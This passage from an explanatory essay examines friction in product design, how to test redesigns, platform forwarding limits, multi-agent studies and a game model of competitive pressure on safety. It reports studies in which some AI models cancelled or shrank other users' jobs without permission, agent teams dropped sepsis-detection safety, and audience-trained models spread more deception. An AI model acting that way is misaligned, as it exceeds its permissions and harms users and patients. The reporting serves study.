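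One objection to such rules is that they are paternalistic, because they treat adults as unable to decide how fast to act. A common reply is that friction, unlike a ban, leaves people free to go ahead, but a long enough series of steps can stop them almost as effectively. For structural harms, a better reply is that a firm's careless approvals also affect its suppliers and rivals, so requiring a check protects others, as requiring working brakes on cars does. The objection is stronger against compulsory pauses in a chatbot used to draft private letters, because overreliance there mostly harms the user.

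Adding friction also raises free speech problems. Even a short delay can matter when people are reporting a disaster or organising a protest, and a government could set delays that mainly hinder its critics. Companies may also argue that the design of a feed or a chatbot is their own expression, or that a compulsory warning forces them to speak. Supporters can answer that a rule should apply to every message alike and keep the delay short, and that courts can strike down one that doesn't. These answers work well for a uniform pause before mass forwarding but less well for a compulsory question, because somebody has to decide its wording.

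The requirement to ignore content also conflicts with the idea that friction should rise with risk. A law could require extra checks on payments above a set amount without regulating anybody's opinions. But the risk of relying on a chatbot's answer depends largely on its subject, since a wrong drug dose can do more harm than a wrong film date. A rule that slowed only medical answers would single out speech by its content, and American courts usually examine such rules much more strictly than rules that ignore content. A rule that slowed every answer would be easier to defend in court but would waste most users' time and encourage them to ignore the pause.

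Lawmakers would also need evidence that the friction they require works, and the experiments do not support any single device. A law that prescribed a 30-second wait could force firms to keep it even after their employees had learned to ignore it. For systems such as the office agent, it may be better to require a result, such as reviewers catching a minimum share of planted errors, and let each vendor find the least burdensome way to achieve it.

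## Testing whether a redesign works in real use

Most experiments on friction lasted minutes and used people who had no job or customers at stake. A vendor selling a redesigned approval screen needs to know how clerks use it after six months, with real suppliers waiting for their money. A sound test takes five steps:

1. Choose an outcome that measures the harm rather than clicks.
2. Decide at random who gets the new design and who keeps the old one.
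3. Follow people for long enough that habits form.
4. Check whether they move to another product.
5. Measure the group as well as the individual.

### The five steps for the office agent

For the invented office agent, the number of invoices that clerks open is easy to record but is a poor outcome measure, because the new screen guarantees it will rise. Better measures are the share of planted false invoices that clerks catch and the share of last month's payments that someone at the firm can explain. The team should choose its main outcome measure before the trial starts. If it compares 20 unrelated measures at the usual 5% threshold, it can expect about one to look like a real effect by chance.

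Without random assignment, careful firms would choose the careful screen, and the vendor would credit the screen with the results of their habits. The vendor should assign whole offices rather than single clerks, since clerks at neighbouring desks share work and copy each other. Assigning whole offices makes the trial less precise, because people in one office tend to resemble each other. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ measures how alike people in the same group are, from 0 to 1. With 40 offices of ten clerks and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 400 clerks provide about as much information as 210 independent ones.

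People also pay more attention to a screen when it is new, so the vendor should plant false invoices in the first week and again after three and six months. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, attention faded within a single session, so a short trial can easily make a design that depends on attention look better than it is.

Suppose 100 firms receive the new screen and 40 of them leave for a faster product. Clerks at the 60 firms that stay catch 80% of false invoices, clerks at the 40 that leave catch 20%, and clerks with the old screen catch 30%. If the vendor looks only at the firms that stayed, the redesign appears to raise the catch rate by 50 percentage points. Across all 100 firms the catch rate is 56%, so the true gain is 26 points. Comparing all the firms in the groups they were randomly assigned to is called an intention-to-treat analysis. It is the right comparison for a structural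 harm, because a careless approval hurts a supplier whichever product the clerk was using. The vendor has to arrange this analysis in advance, since it cannot plant test invoices at a firm that is no longer its customer.

The last step guards against harm shifting from some members of a group to others. If clerks with the new screen pass their unflagged payments to colleagues, their own records will improve while the office makes as many mistakes as before.

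### Two chatbots in mathematics classes

A school trial shows how much the choice of outcome matters. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. For GPT Tutor, teachers supplied the correct solutions and common mistakes, and the model was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. The trial covered about 50 classes, in which the school had already placed students at random. Each class used one of the chatbots or only books and notes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, students reviewed a topic, practised with their class's assigned help and then sat an exam without any help.

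| Compared with books and notes only | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice score, with the chatbot | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam score, without it | 17% lower | No reliable difference |

A company that measured only practice scores would have concluded that both products helped students learn. A survey would also have misled the company, because students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam, though they had not.

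Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a crutch. Students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" They may instead have done worse on the exam because GPT Base misled them, since it solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. But its most common kind of mistake, faulty logic, was not reliably linked to how much worse its users did on the matching exam problems. Newer models make far fewer such mistakes, which probably makes asking for the answer more tempting. The trial cannot show which safeguard helped, because GPT Tutor had both the teachers' solutions and the instruction to withhold them.

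The trial handled the first two steps of a sound test well, but students took each exam right after practicing, so the results are weak evidence about habits that take years to form. Staff also kept students from using other applications or websites. This kept the comparison clean, but it ruled out an obvious way for the redesign to fail, since a student who gets tired of hints while doing homework can open an ordinary chatbot in another window.

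Later research has not settled whether such safeguards work in general. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University identified only 52 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect in their collection of 1,686 on AI in education. Students generally learned more when AI explained material than when it did their work, though neither use helped consistently. The review found no evidence yet on whether any gains last. Combining weak studies does not solve the problem. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in such analyses.

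Some of the newer trials contradict the Turkish result. In one, 199 American college students learned more from immediate answers with explanations than from a chatbot that offered encouragement and hints first. In another, 241 German pupils learned about as much from ordinary ChatGPT as from versions with prompts about learning strategies. A third study tested a cognitive forcing function, making college students attempt a task before they could use AI, and found no significant benefit. Walker and colleagues point out that the Turkish tutor used teachers' guidance and never gave the answer, while the American one used guidance written by AI and eventually revealed the answer. Two products described as having "guardrails" can therefore affect learning quite differently, so a team cannot rely on a trial of somebody else's version.

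The review also describes a way to detect people using another product. Researchers studied an online mathematics platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Students could easily paste its text problems into a chatbot, but not its graph problems. After the release, they spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and they did relatively worse on the text problems in supervised tests. The platform could not record what students did in other windows, but this difference suggests that many were using ChatGPT. The office agent's vendor could similarly compare invoices that clerks can paste into a general chatbot with ones they cannot.

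### Three features on social platforms

Social media companies have tried friction on far more people than any academic trial has, but their published results rarely measure harm. The messaging app WhatsApp has the longest record. It began testing limits on forwarding in July 2018, after rumours on the app had contributed to lynchings in India, according to MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020). Users could previously forward a message to up to 256 chats. After a six-month test, WhatsApp limited everybody to five chats at once, according to an update in its *More changes to forwarding* (2018).

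WhatsApp later reported that forwarding had fallen by 25% worldwide when it introduced these earlier limits. In April 2020 it allowed users to send a message that had already been forwarded many times to only one chat at a time. The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020) reported that the number of these messages had fallen by 70% about two weeks later. Both drops are large for such a small restriction. But the figures count messages, including jokes and prayers, and don't measure how many people believed a false rumour or acted on one. The second figure also compares two periods early in the pandemic, when forwarding was changing quickly anyway, and WhatsApp published no comparison with users who had no limit.

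Outside researchers had to estimate how forwarding limits affected the whole network. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) collected images from thousands of public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and modelled their spread as an infection, in which users exposed to a message passed it on with some probability. In the model, the limits slowed the spread at least tenfold, but a sufficiently viral message still reached nearly everyone. The delay can still be useful, because 80% of the images disappeared within two days and fact-checkers may need only a little time. The model covered only public groups, so it may not describe how messages spread among families and friends.

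Users also found ways around the limit. WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* explains that each message carries a hidden counter that goes up whenever somebody forwards it. A user who saves a picture and posts it as new presumably restarts the count. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 Brazilian political groups. It found that 59% of duplicates of content WhatsApp had marked as forwarded many times did not carry the mark, so WhatsApp's own count of marked messages would miss them.

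WhatsApp has tightened its forwarding limits. In 2022 it began to stop users from sending any forwarded message to more than one group at a time, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is enabling new forwarding limits*. But the maximum group size has grown. In 2019 a group could have 256 members, so five full groups held 1,280 people. A single group can now have 1,500, as Moon (2026) reports in *WhatsApp's group chats can now have up to 1,500 members*. Forwarding a message to one full group can therefore reach more people than forwarding it to five could in 2019, though few groups are that large. A team that tests a feature only once may not notice when another change to the product weakens it.

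Twitter tried two prompts in 2020. When users were about to share an article they had not opened, the first prompt asked whether they wanted to read it. The company reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that some then decided not to share them. Opening an article is closer to the aim than sharing it, but people can open an article without reading it. Twitter said it would show the prompt to everyone, but it is unclear whether the platform, now called X, still uses it.

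The second prompt, before the American presidential election, encouraged people to add a comment when they shared a post. Comments became more common, but Twitter found that 45% of the additional comments were single-word affirmations and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. Total sharing fell by 20%. Twitter withdrew the prompt in December 2020 because it had not produced the thoughtful comments the company wanted. The same result might have counted as a success if the aim had been to slow the spread of rumours, so there is good reason to define the harm before looking at the data.

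In 2023, TikTok set a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers, who had to enter a passcode to continue past it. In October 2024, NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported on internal documents from a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky that describe the company's tests. Teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. In one document, TikTok measured the tool's success by whether media coverage improved public trust in the company, and a project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce the time people spent. TikTok replied that the lawsuit quoted outdated documents selectively. It still listed the limit among its protections for teenagers in 2025. The public learned about the test only because of a lawsuit and a faulty redaction, so outsiders should probably not assume that the results companies publish are typical.

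### Measuring the group

A change can affect what a group achieves while barely changing average individual behaviour, so a test that measures only the average can miss the effect. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) illustrates this with 24 groups of nine agents. Each agent could send a request to resource A or B, or wait. A group finished all eight of its jobs only if A received at least six requests and B at least two. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same random number, and in another each saw a different one. The total number of requests to A was almost the same in both conditions, at 160 and 158 out of 216. But when the agents saw different numbers, nine groups sent enough requests to each resource to finish all their jobs.

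Groups matter more as people send agents to deal with shared budgets and calendars. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two arrangements in 77 scenarios. Either a single agent served all the users, or each user had their own agent and the agents could send each other messages. These are the results for one model, Claude Opus 5:

| What the users shared | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
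|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes before a release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as separate assistants did. This was partly because the separate assistants didn't always read their messages. The agent that placed the final order had nearly always been sent the request, but had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time when it ordered. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages helped considerably.

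Paliskara and colleagues tested this check by rerunning attempts that had failed. With the check, 73% of the failed Opus 5 attempts succeeded. Without any change, 46% succeeded because the agents behave differently each time. When only a lead agent could place the order, 47% succeeded, which is practically no improvement. Without the unchanged reruns for comparison, this restriction would have seemed to fix almost half the failures. Redesign teams easily make this mistake when they try a new screen only at the offices with the worst recent records, since some of those offices would have improved anyway.

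A group's total can also hide how its members were treated. In the computing scenarios, some OpenAI and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, and the attempts in which this happened usually scored higher. A team should therefore record who gained and who lost as well as the total.

Teams of agents with a common goal can go wrong too. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no solution could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each would bring the average to $1,445. The task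 therefore showed whether the agents would give up safety or savings.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents sacrificed far more safety than a single agent. The share of sepsis cases that the team's software caught was about 59 percentage points lower. With two older models the gap was five points or less, but on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model. A vendor therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing a single agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

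Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent kept to its own part of the software, so agents were less likely to check whether the whole was safe. When they noticed a problem, they often ignored it or treated it as another agent's responsibility. A group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a lead agent responsible for the whole system and able to change any part of it. To check whether this did more than remind the agents about safety, the researchers also compared the teams with a single agent given a similar reminder.

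This is good evidence that the assignment of responsibility matters, at least for Claude models on these tasks. The remedy is more expensive, because software that catches more sepsis cases necessarily costs more to use. It also requires someone to be in charge of all the agents. Paliskara and colleagues warn that when agents belonging to different people share a workspace, there may be nobody to appoint a lead.

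Experimenting on an entire social network of real people is much harder, so some researchers simulate one. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg built a simple platform where language models played users who could post, repost and follow each other. The platform developed partisan echo chambers, a small elite with most of the influence and a bias towards extreme voices. They tried six redesigns, including a chronological feed and an algorithm that favours posts with appeal across political divides. The improvements were modest, and some changes made the problems worse. This suggests that a better feed may not be enough if the harm comes from how people react to and follow each other.

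Simulated users may not behave like real ones, so simulations are best for rejecting weak ideas before an expensive trial. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) used 13,835 simulated users to compare three ways of exposing people to verified news. Moving news to the top of the feed increased engagement with news most. The researchers checked one of the other methods, adding more news, against a study of real people and found an effect in the same direction. That supports using the simulation for early comparisons, but the outcome measured was again engagement, not whether people were better informed.

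### What a trial can miss

Even a trial that follows all five steps can miss a rare disaster. Suppose a ruinous fraud slips past an office's clerks once in 10,000 months of work. A trial with 200 offices over six months covers only 1,200 office-months, so it will probably see no such fraud with either screen. If an event never occurs in n independent observations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. For 1,200 office-months that is one in 400, or 25 times the real rate. Planted invoices help because the team can plant them as often as it likes, but they only represent frauds that somebody has thought of.

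Slow harms are also hard to detect because they may appear long after a trial ends. If trainees stop learning to judge invoices, the damage may appear only when experienced clerks retire. A trial can measure an early sign, such as how well new staff check invoices when the agent is switched off, but the team has to assume that this predicts what will happen ten years later. Indirect stakeholders can also be harmed without appearing in the trial's data, so the team has to collect information from them separately.

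The largest gap in a trial within one product is that it does not test how the redesign would fare in a competitive market. Rivals that do not know about the trial will not cut their prices or advertise a faster screen in response, and a firm that receives the new screen free for six months has not decided to pay for it. The A/B tests in which chatbot companies compare two versions on their own users have the same limitation. Tracking which customers leave helps, but it shows only how they respond to the products rivals already sell.

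A trial can also overstate how many clients firms would lose if they all adopted the redesign. Suppose two payment firms with 100 clients each take part, and the one with the slower screen loses ten clients to the other. The firms end the trial 20 clients apart, at 90 and 110. If both had used the slower screen, clients would have had no faster rival to switch to, and each firm might have kept its 100. A manager would therefore have good reason to reject the screen based on the same data that would give a regulator, who can require it of both firms, good reason to do so.

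## Working out whether competitors will undo the redesign

A trial cannot test a redesign against competitors, but a team can roughly judge beforehand whether competition will undo it. The team can write out why that might happen, then check each step of the reasoning against its own market.

### The argument from competition

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Firms keep the designs that users or buyers choose, and drop the rest.
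2. The harmful feature makes a product more appealing to those users or buyers.
3. The harm falls on other people or comes later, so it does not put buyers off.
4. Nothing else, such as reputation, liability or regulation, rewards the safer design enough to make up for the lost sales.
5. Therefore, a firm that redesigns alone will either abandon the redesign or lose its market.

In the invented office-agent example, the harmful feature is an approval screen that lets a clerk get through 200 payments in 17 minutes. Buyers like the speed, but suppliers and future trainees bear much of the harm.

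Competition can spread a practice even among people who dislike it, so the argument does not depend on greedy managers. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) applies similar reasoning to child labour. A firm that hires children has lower costs and can cut its prices, which reduces its competitors' profits. A competing owner who would rather not employ children then has less money to spend on that preference, and in the extreme case has to hire children too or close.

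If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. But the fourth premise depends on the size of the reward for the safer design, which may be too small. A simple model shows how large the reward has to be.

### A market with two firms

Suppose two firms split a market worth 100 equally, so each earns 50. A firm that redesigns alone loses a fraction *s* of its customers to its rival. The redesign also brings the firm a net private gain *b*, which covers all other effects on the firm, such as fewer refunds, cheaper insurance and the cost of building the new design. If the costs exceed the savings, *b* is negative.

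If the rival keeps the old design, a firm earns 50 by keeping it too and 50 − 50*s* + *b* by redesigning. If the rival has redesigned, the firm earns 50 + 50*s* by keeping the old design and 50 + *b* by redesigning. In both cases, the firm earns more by redesigning only if *b* is greater than 50*s*, so it does not have to guess what its rival will do.

With *s* = 0.2 and *b* = 4, the earnings are:

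| | Firm B keeps the old design | Firm B redesigns |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps the old design** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 60, B earns 44 |
| **Firm A redesigns** | A earns 44, B earns 60 | A earns 54, B earns 54 |

The gain of 4 is below the threshold of 10, so both firms keep the old design and earn 50, although both would earn 54 if both changed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) describes such a dilemma as a conflict between a choice's effect on the person who makes it and its larger, opposite effect on the other person. Here, redesigning lowers a firm's own earnings by 6 and raises its rival's by 10.

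A penalty on the old design reverses the choice if it exceeds 50*s* − *b*, which is 6 in this example. With a penalty of 7, a firm does better by redesigning, whatever its rival does. Both firms then earn 54, and neither pays the penalty. This assumes a regulator always notices the old design. If it catches only one violation in four, the penalty has to exceed 24.

### Three cases

**When *b* is above 50*s*, firms redesign without being required to.** If *b* were 12, a firm that redesigned alone would earn 52 instead of 50. A rule would do little except make the slower firm redesign sooner.

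**When *b* is between 0 and 50*s*, firms gain from a common rule but will not change alone.** Schelling quotes an ice hockey player who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. The player added, "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them". Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, find something similar in a model of online services that earn money from users' attention. If making a service more addictive is costly enough, competing platforms make their services so addictive that each would earn more under a cap on addictiveness that applied to them all.

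Companies sometimes say which measures they will adopt alone and which must also apply to their competitors. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's share-offering documents indicate that it will accept outside evaluators on its own, but that the rest of its plan for pacing AI development has to apply across the industry.

A common rule does not always need to cover every firm. Suppose ten vendors earn 10 each. A vendor that redesigns gains 0.8 but loses 2 in sales if all nine rivals keep the old design, and proportionately less if fewer do. If six vendors redesign together, each earns about 9.9, less than before. If seven do, each earns about 10.1. Schelling draws attention to the smallest group that can gain by acting together, which here is seven. But the three vendors that stay out pick up the lost sales and earn about 11.6 each, so every member of the group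 is tempted to leave.

**When *b* is below 0, firms oppose the rule even if the public gains.** If *b* were −3, each firm would earn 47 after a joint redesign, a combined loss of 6. If the old design did 30 of harm to outsiders, the redesign would still be worth making, but the penalty would have to exceed 13 and the firms would have good reason to lobby against the rule.

Until somebody proposes a rule, firms with a small positive *b* and firms with a negative *b* both keep the old design, so a team can't tell them apart by their behavior. The team can ask vendors whether they would support a rule that bound everyone, but the answers can mislead. A large vendor may support a rule because it would cost smaller rivals more, and a vendor that has already redesigned may oppose one because the rule would end its advantage.

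### What determines how many customers leave

Switching costs lower *s*. A firm that has connected the office agent to its bank, trained its staff and stored years of records will not leave over a slower screen. But switching costs don't deter customers who have not yet chosen a product from picking a competitor, so a vendor that loses few customers in the first year may still be losing future ones.

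Quality that buyers can see also lowers *s*, but safety is often hard to see. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) compare AI with aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot judge for themselves. Publishing the results of tests with planted invoices would let buyers compare office agents on safety as well as speed.

A monopolist has no rival to lose customers to, so *s* is close to zero and any positive *b* is enough, but a monopoly can still be harmful. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a more addictive service is less worth joining but takes more of people's time once they have joined. When users have little time to spare, a monopolist gets all of it anyway and has no reason to make its service addictive, whereas two competing platforms make theirs addictive to take time from each other. When users have plenty of time, a monopolist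 makes its service so addictive that people are barely willing to join, and competition can help by giving them an alternative.

In the same model, platforms would also drop their addictive features altogether if people could join only one, because they would compete to be the one people chose. They would do the same if they charged a fixed price instead of selling attention. A firm usually buys one office agent and pays for it, so the vendor has less reason than a social network to waste the buyer's time. Neither result protects a supplier, because the supplier does not choose the agent.

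### Exceptions to the premises

Some designs survive out of habit, not because buyers prefer them, as the first premise assumes. The hockey players had a competitive reason for not wearing helmets, which they believed would make them less effective, but they also mentioned vanity and fear of ridicule. If the office agent's large "approve" button is there only because the designers copied it from shopping websites, the first vendor to change it may lose no customers. Managers' predictions that customers will leave are weak evidence, and so are their promises to change. After seeing a teammate's head injury, one hockey player announced that he would wear a helmet, but Schelling noted that he still played without one.

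Firms may also keep a design because their owners or staff care about it, even if buyers do not prefer it. Askell and colleagues point out that assuming companies care only about profit is a worst case. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, allow for workers who accept lower pay, and investors who accept lower returns, from a firm they consider ethical. Their willingness to do so would raise *b* in the two-firm model. Professional norms could have a similar effect if, for example, accountants refused to work for firms that pay invoices nobody has read. Shleifer expects moral pressure to work best on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike, and to fail where competition has left no profit margin.

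The second premise is false wherever buyers dislike the harmful feature. An insurer that has paid for several frauds may want its clients to use the slower screen. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when firms cannot change their prices, stronger competition worsens conduct if buyers want the harmful feature and improves it if they object. A team therefore has to find out what buyers want before it blames competition.

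The third premise is often only partly true. Askell and colleagues give examples that fit it well, such as software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its errors hurt the accused more than the court that bought it. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues add that short-term thinking in companies and politics tends to miss harms that build up slowly. But some of the harm usually falls on the buyer, as when a firm pays a forged invoice and loses its own money.

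*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing firms that rent a language model from one provider and do pay for the harm it causes, as a travel agency might if its chatbot gave a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation. Each firm invests in safety partly to cut its own costs and partly to take sales from the others. Competition therefore helps safety in this model, because the firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. For two firms whose products are partial substitutes, Tsoy's formulas imply that they invest about 15% more, if doubling the amount of safety data halves the cost of accidents.

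The provider may still invest too little in safety. Its work makes the AI model safer for every firm, but it negotiates a fee with each one separately and captures only part of the benefit. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but separate bargaining does not lead them to do so. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare does not count the harm accidents do to consumers. It gives a reason to expect the office agent's customers to demand protection against forged invoices, but not against wrongly rejecting a small supplier's invoice, which may even save them money.

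As for the fourth premise, other industries show that rewards for safety can be large enough. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and the market make them pay for more of the harm they cause. They think all three are weaker for AI, because buyers and regulators know little about the systems and much of the harm falls on third parties. The premise therefore describes current conditions, which a legislature or an insurer could change.

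Some buyers will also pay for a safer product. Davies, in *Abstinence from Child Labor and Profit Seeking*, considers two firms whose customers differ in how much they value goods made without child labour. Both firms earn more if only one avoids child labour, because they no longer compete for the same buyers. The firm that abstains may therefore not want a ban on its rival's practice. A redesign could likewise survive in only part of the market, a possibility that the argument from competition leaves out. The careful office agent might sell well to hospitals and charities while everyone else buys the fast one. That would be a reasonable business for the vendor, but it would leave most of the structural harm in place.

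Reputation might widen that part of the market over time, though Shleifer doubts that firms can wait for it. Public opinion may eventually turn against a practice, but a firm that gives it up early can go out of business first. He is more hopeful about economic growth, which competition promotes and which makes people more willing to pay for ethical conduct.

### Lowering the price instead

A more general objection is that a firm with a less convenient product can make up for it by charging less. The redesigned approval screen takes a clerk about 43 more minutes a day. If a clerk costs $30 an hour, that is $21.50 a day, or roughly $450 a month. A vendor that cut its price by $450 a month for each clerk would leave its customers no worse off, so they would have no reason to switch.

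Dewatripont and Tirole use this reasoning to show that, when prices can move freely, the strength of competition has no effect on how ethically profitable firms behave. Stronger competition makes customers quicker to leave, which increases the temptation to cut corners, but it also reduces the profit on each customer, so winning one by cutting corners is worth less. In their model the two effects cancel exactly. A vendor that values the good done by the slower screen at more than $450 a month per clerk will offer it regardless of how many rivals it has.

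This argument shows that competition is not to blame for every bad design, but it reassures a redesign team only if two conditions hold. First, the vendor must care about the harm in proportion to its size. If *b* were negative, a vendor interested only in profit would keep the fast screen even as a monopolist. Second, the price must have room to fall. A vendor that charges $300 a month cannot offer a discount of $450, and a free chatbot cannot become cheaper. Dewatripont and Tirole find that intense competition can reduce the most ethical firms to breaking even, and all firms then converge on the standards of the least ethical profit-making firm. A vendor that redesigns alone on principle is likely to face this pressure.

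### What the model leaves out

An agreement between existing vendors to redesign is fragile unless something also binds newcomers. Suppose both vendors redesign, and a newcomer offers the old design and takes a fifth of each vendor's customers. The two vendors now earn 44 each, less than before they redesigned, and the newcomer earns 20.

Rival states have no regulator above them to impose a penalty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own AI development if they think others are not doing the same. Askell and colleagues write that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so companies may respond to a national rule by taking the old design abroad.

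The firms in the model also choose only once. In a market that lasts for years, a firm that breaks an agreement earns 60 instead of 54 in the first year, but if its rival then returns to the old design, both earn 50. The firm that cheated gains 6 once and earns 4 less in every later year, so a firm that plans three years ahead may keep the agreement. This deters cheating only if the rival notices it quickly, which is easier when the redesign is a visible approval screen than when it is a change in how an AI model is trained.

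Companies that learn by copying what earns more can also become less safe. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models AI companies that compete for a prize and gradually copy whichever strategy earns more. Skipping precautions makes a company faster but risks a disaster that would lose it the prize. When skipping them makes a company 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large, the companies as a group are better off being safe if the risk of disaster exceeds about 33%. But if nobody detects unsafe behaviour, they learn to be safe only when the risk exceeds about 78%. Bova and colleagues call the range between these figures a dilemma zone. A regulator that is good at detecting unsafe companies can shrink this zone, but may also slow companies down when the risk is low.

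Buyers learn too, so *s* can change. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) treats the quality of online content and how selective its audience is as adapting to each other. Firms that have used a careful office agent might similarly come to expect one. Vendors can also respond by changing something other than the feature itself. In an example from *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024), a platform whose rival turns to highly addictive content may respond by showing fewer advertisements.

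Finally, *b* may depend on how many customers a firm keeps. If the gain of 4 came entirely from fewer refunds, a firm that lost a fifth of its customers would gain only 3.2. With *s* = 0.2, a firm would need a full gain above 12.5 to redesign alone, but only above 10 to follow a rival that had already redesigned. With a full gain between 10 and 12.5, each firm would redesign if it trusted the other to do the same, so a credible promise could replace a penalty.

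### Estimating the figures for the office agent

The vendor's team can estimate *b* by listing what the redesign would change in its accounts. Suppose two vendors split a $100 million market equally. Fewer refunds might save one of them $3 million a year and better insurance terms another $2 million, while support for the new screen costs $1 million. Then *b* is $4 million, or 8% of the vendor's $50 million share, so the redesign pays for itself if the vendor loses less than 8% of its customers. If customers leave at the same rate as in the invented trial of two payment firms, where ten clients in 100 moved to the faster rival, the vendor loses slightly more than it gains. Winning over auditors might be enough to make up the difference.

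The answer may differ for another harm caused by the same agent, so the team should estimate *s* and *b* separately for each change it proposes. Preventing wrong payments saves customers money, so *b* is probably positive. Keeping people involved in decisions requires customers to employ clerks they hoped to do without, so they may pay less for the agent, and *b* is probably negative. The vendor may therefore oppose a rule requiring human involvement even while supporting one on wrong payments.

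## What experiments and company decisions show about competitive pressure

According to the argument from competition, a redesign by one firm alone will not last. The argument has four premises: firms keep the designs that customers choose, harmful features attract customers, the harm does not drive those customers away, and nothing else rewards a safer design enough. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the second premise fairly well, at least for chatbots that flatter their users. Support for the first and third is mixed, and the fourth has several exceptions. The conclusion itself remains largely untested.

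### Whether competing for an audience makes AI more harmful

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models were instructed to stay truthful as they wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing versions, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winner. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

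After training, each model competed against its untrained version, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. In their summary, El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

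The sales and election pairs combine results from different models or training methods. The following results, all for text feedback, compare gains and harms within the same trained model:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Type of harmful content | Share of messages before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
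| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In sales, training added about one misleading pitch in every 300. Even if each of those pitches turned a certain loss into a win, they would explain only a third of a percentage point of the six-point gain. Unless GPT-4o missed subtler exaggerations, most of the gain came from something else, and a company could probably remove the misleading pitches and keep most of its extra sales. In the last row, the model became more popular while spreading less disinformation.

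The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits such as age, education and income, rather than by short biographies. Misrepresentation and populism again rose, by 18% and 19% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6%.

El and Zou tested only the sales task on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that training on simulated shoppers can produce pitches that appeal to real ones, but it doesn't establish that false claims made the pitches appealing. Real shoppers can return a product or warn others about it, and El and Zou acknowledge that people with outside knowledge might punish fabrications. Some suppliers also impose limits. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt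 to train one of its models on the election task, though they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

The experiment is better evidence about selection by an audience than about competition between firms. No firm in the simulation loses customers, and a monopolist that tuned its messages to the same audience could get the same result. The researchers also built the first premise into the method by always training the model on the winning message.

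### Whether users prefer what harms them

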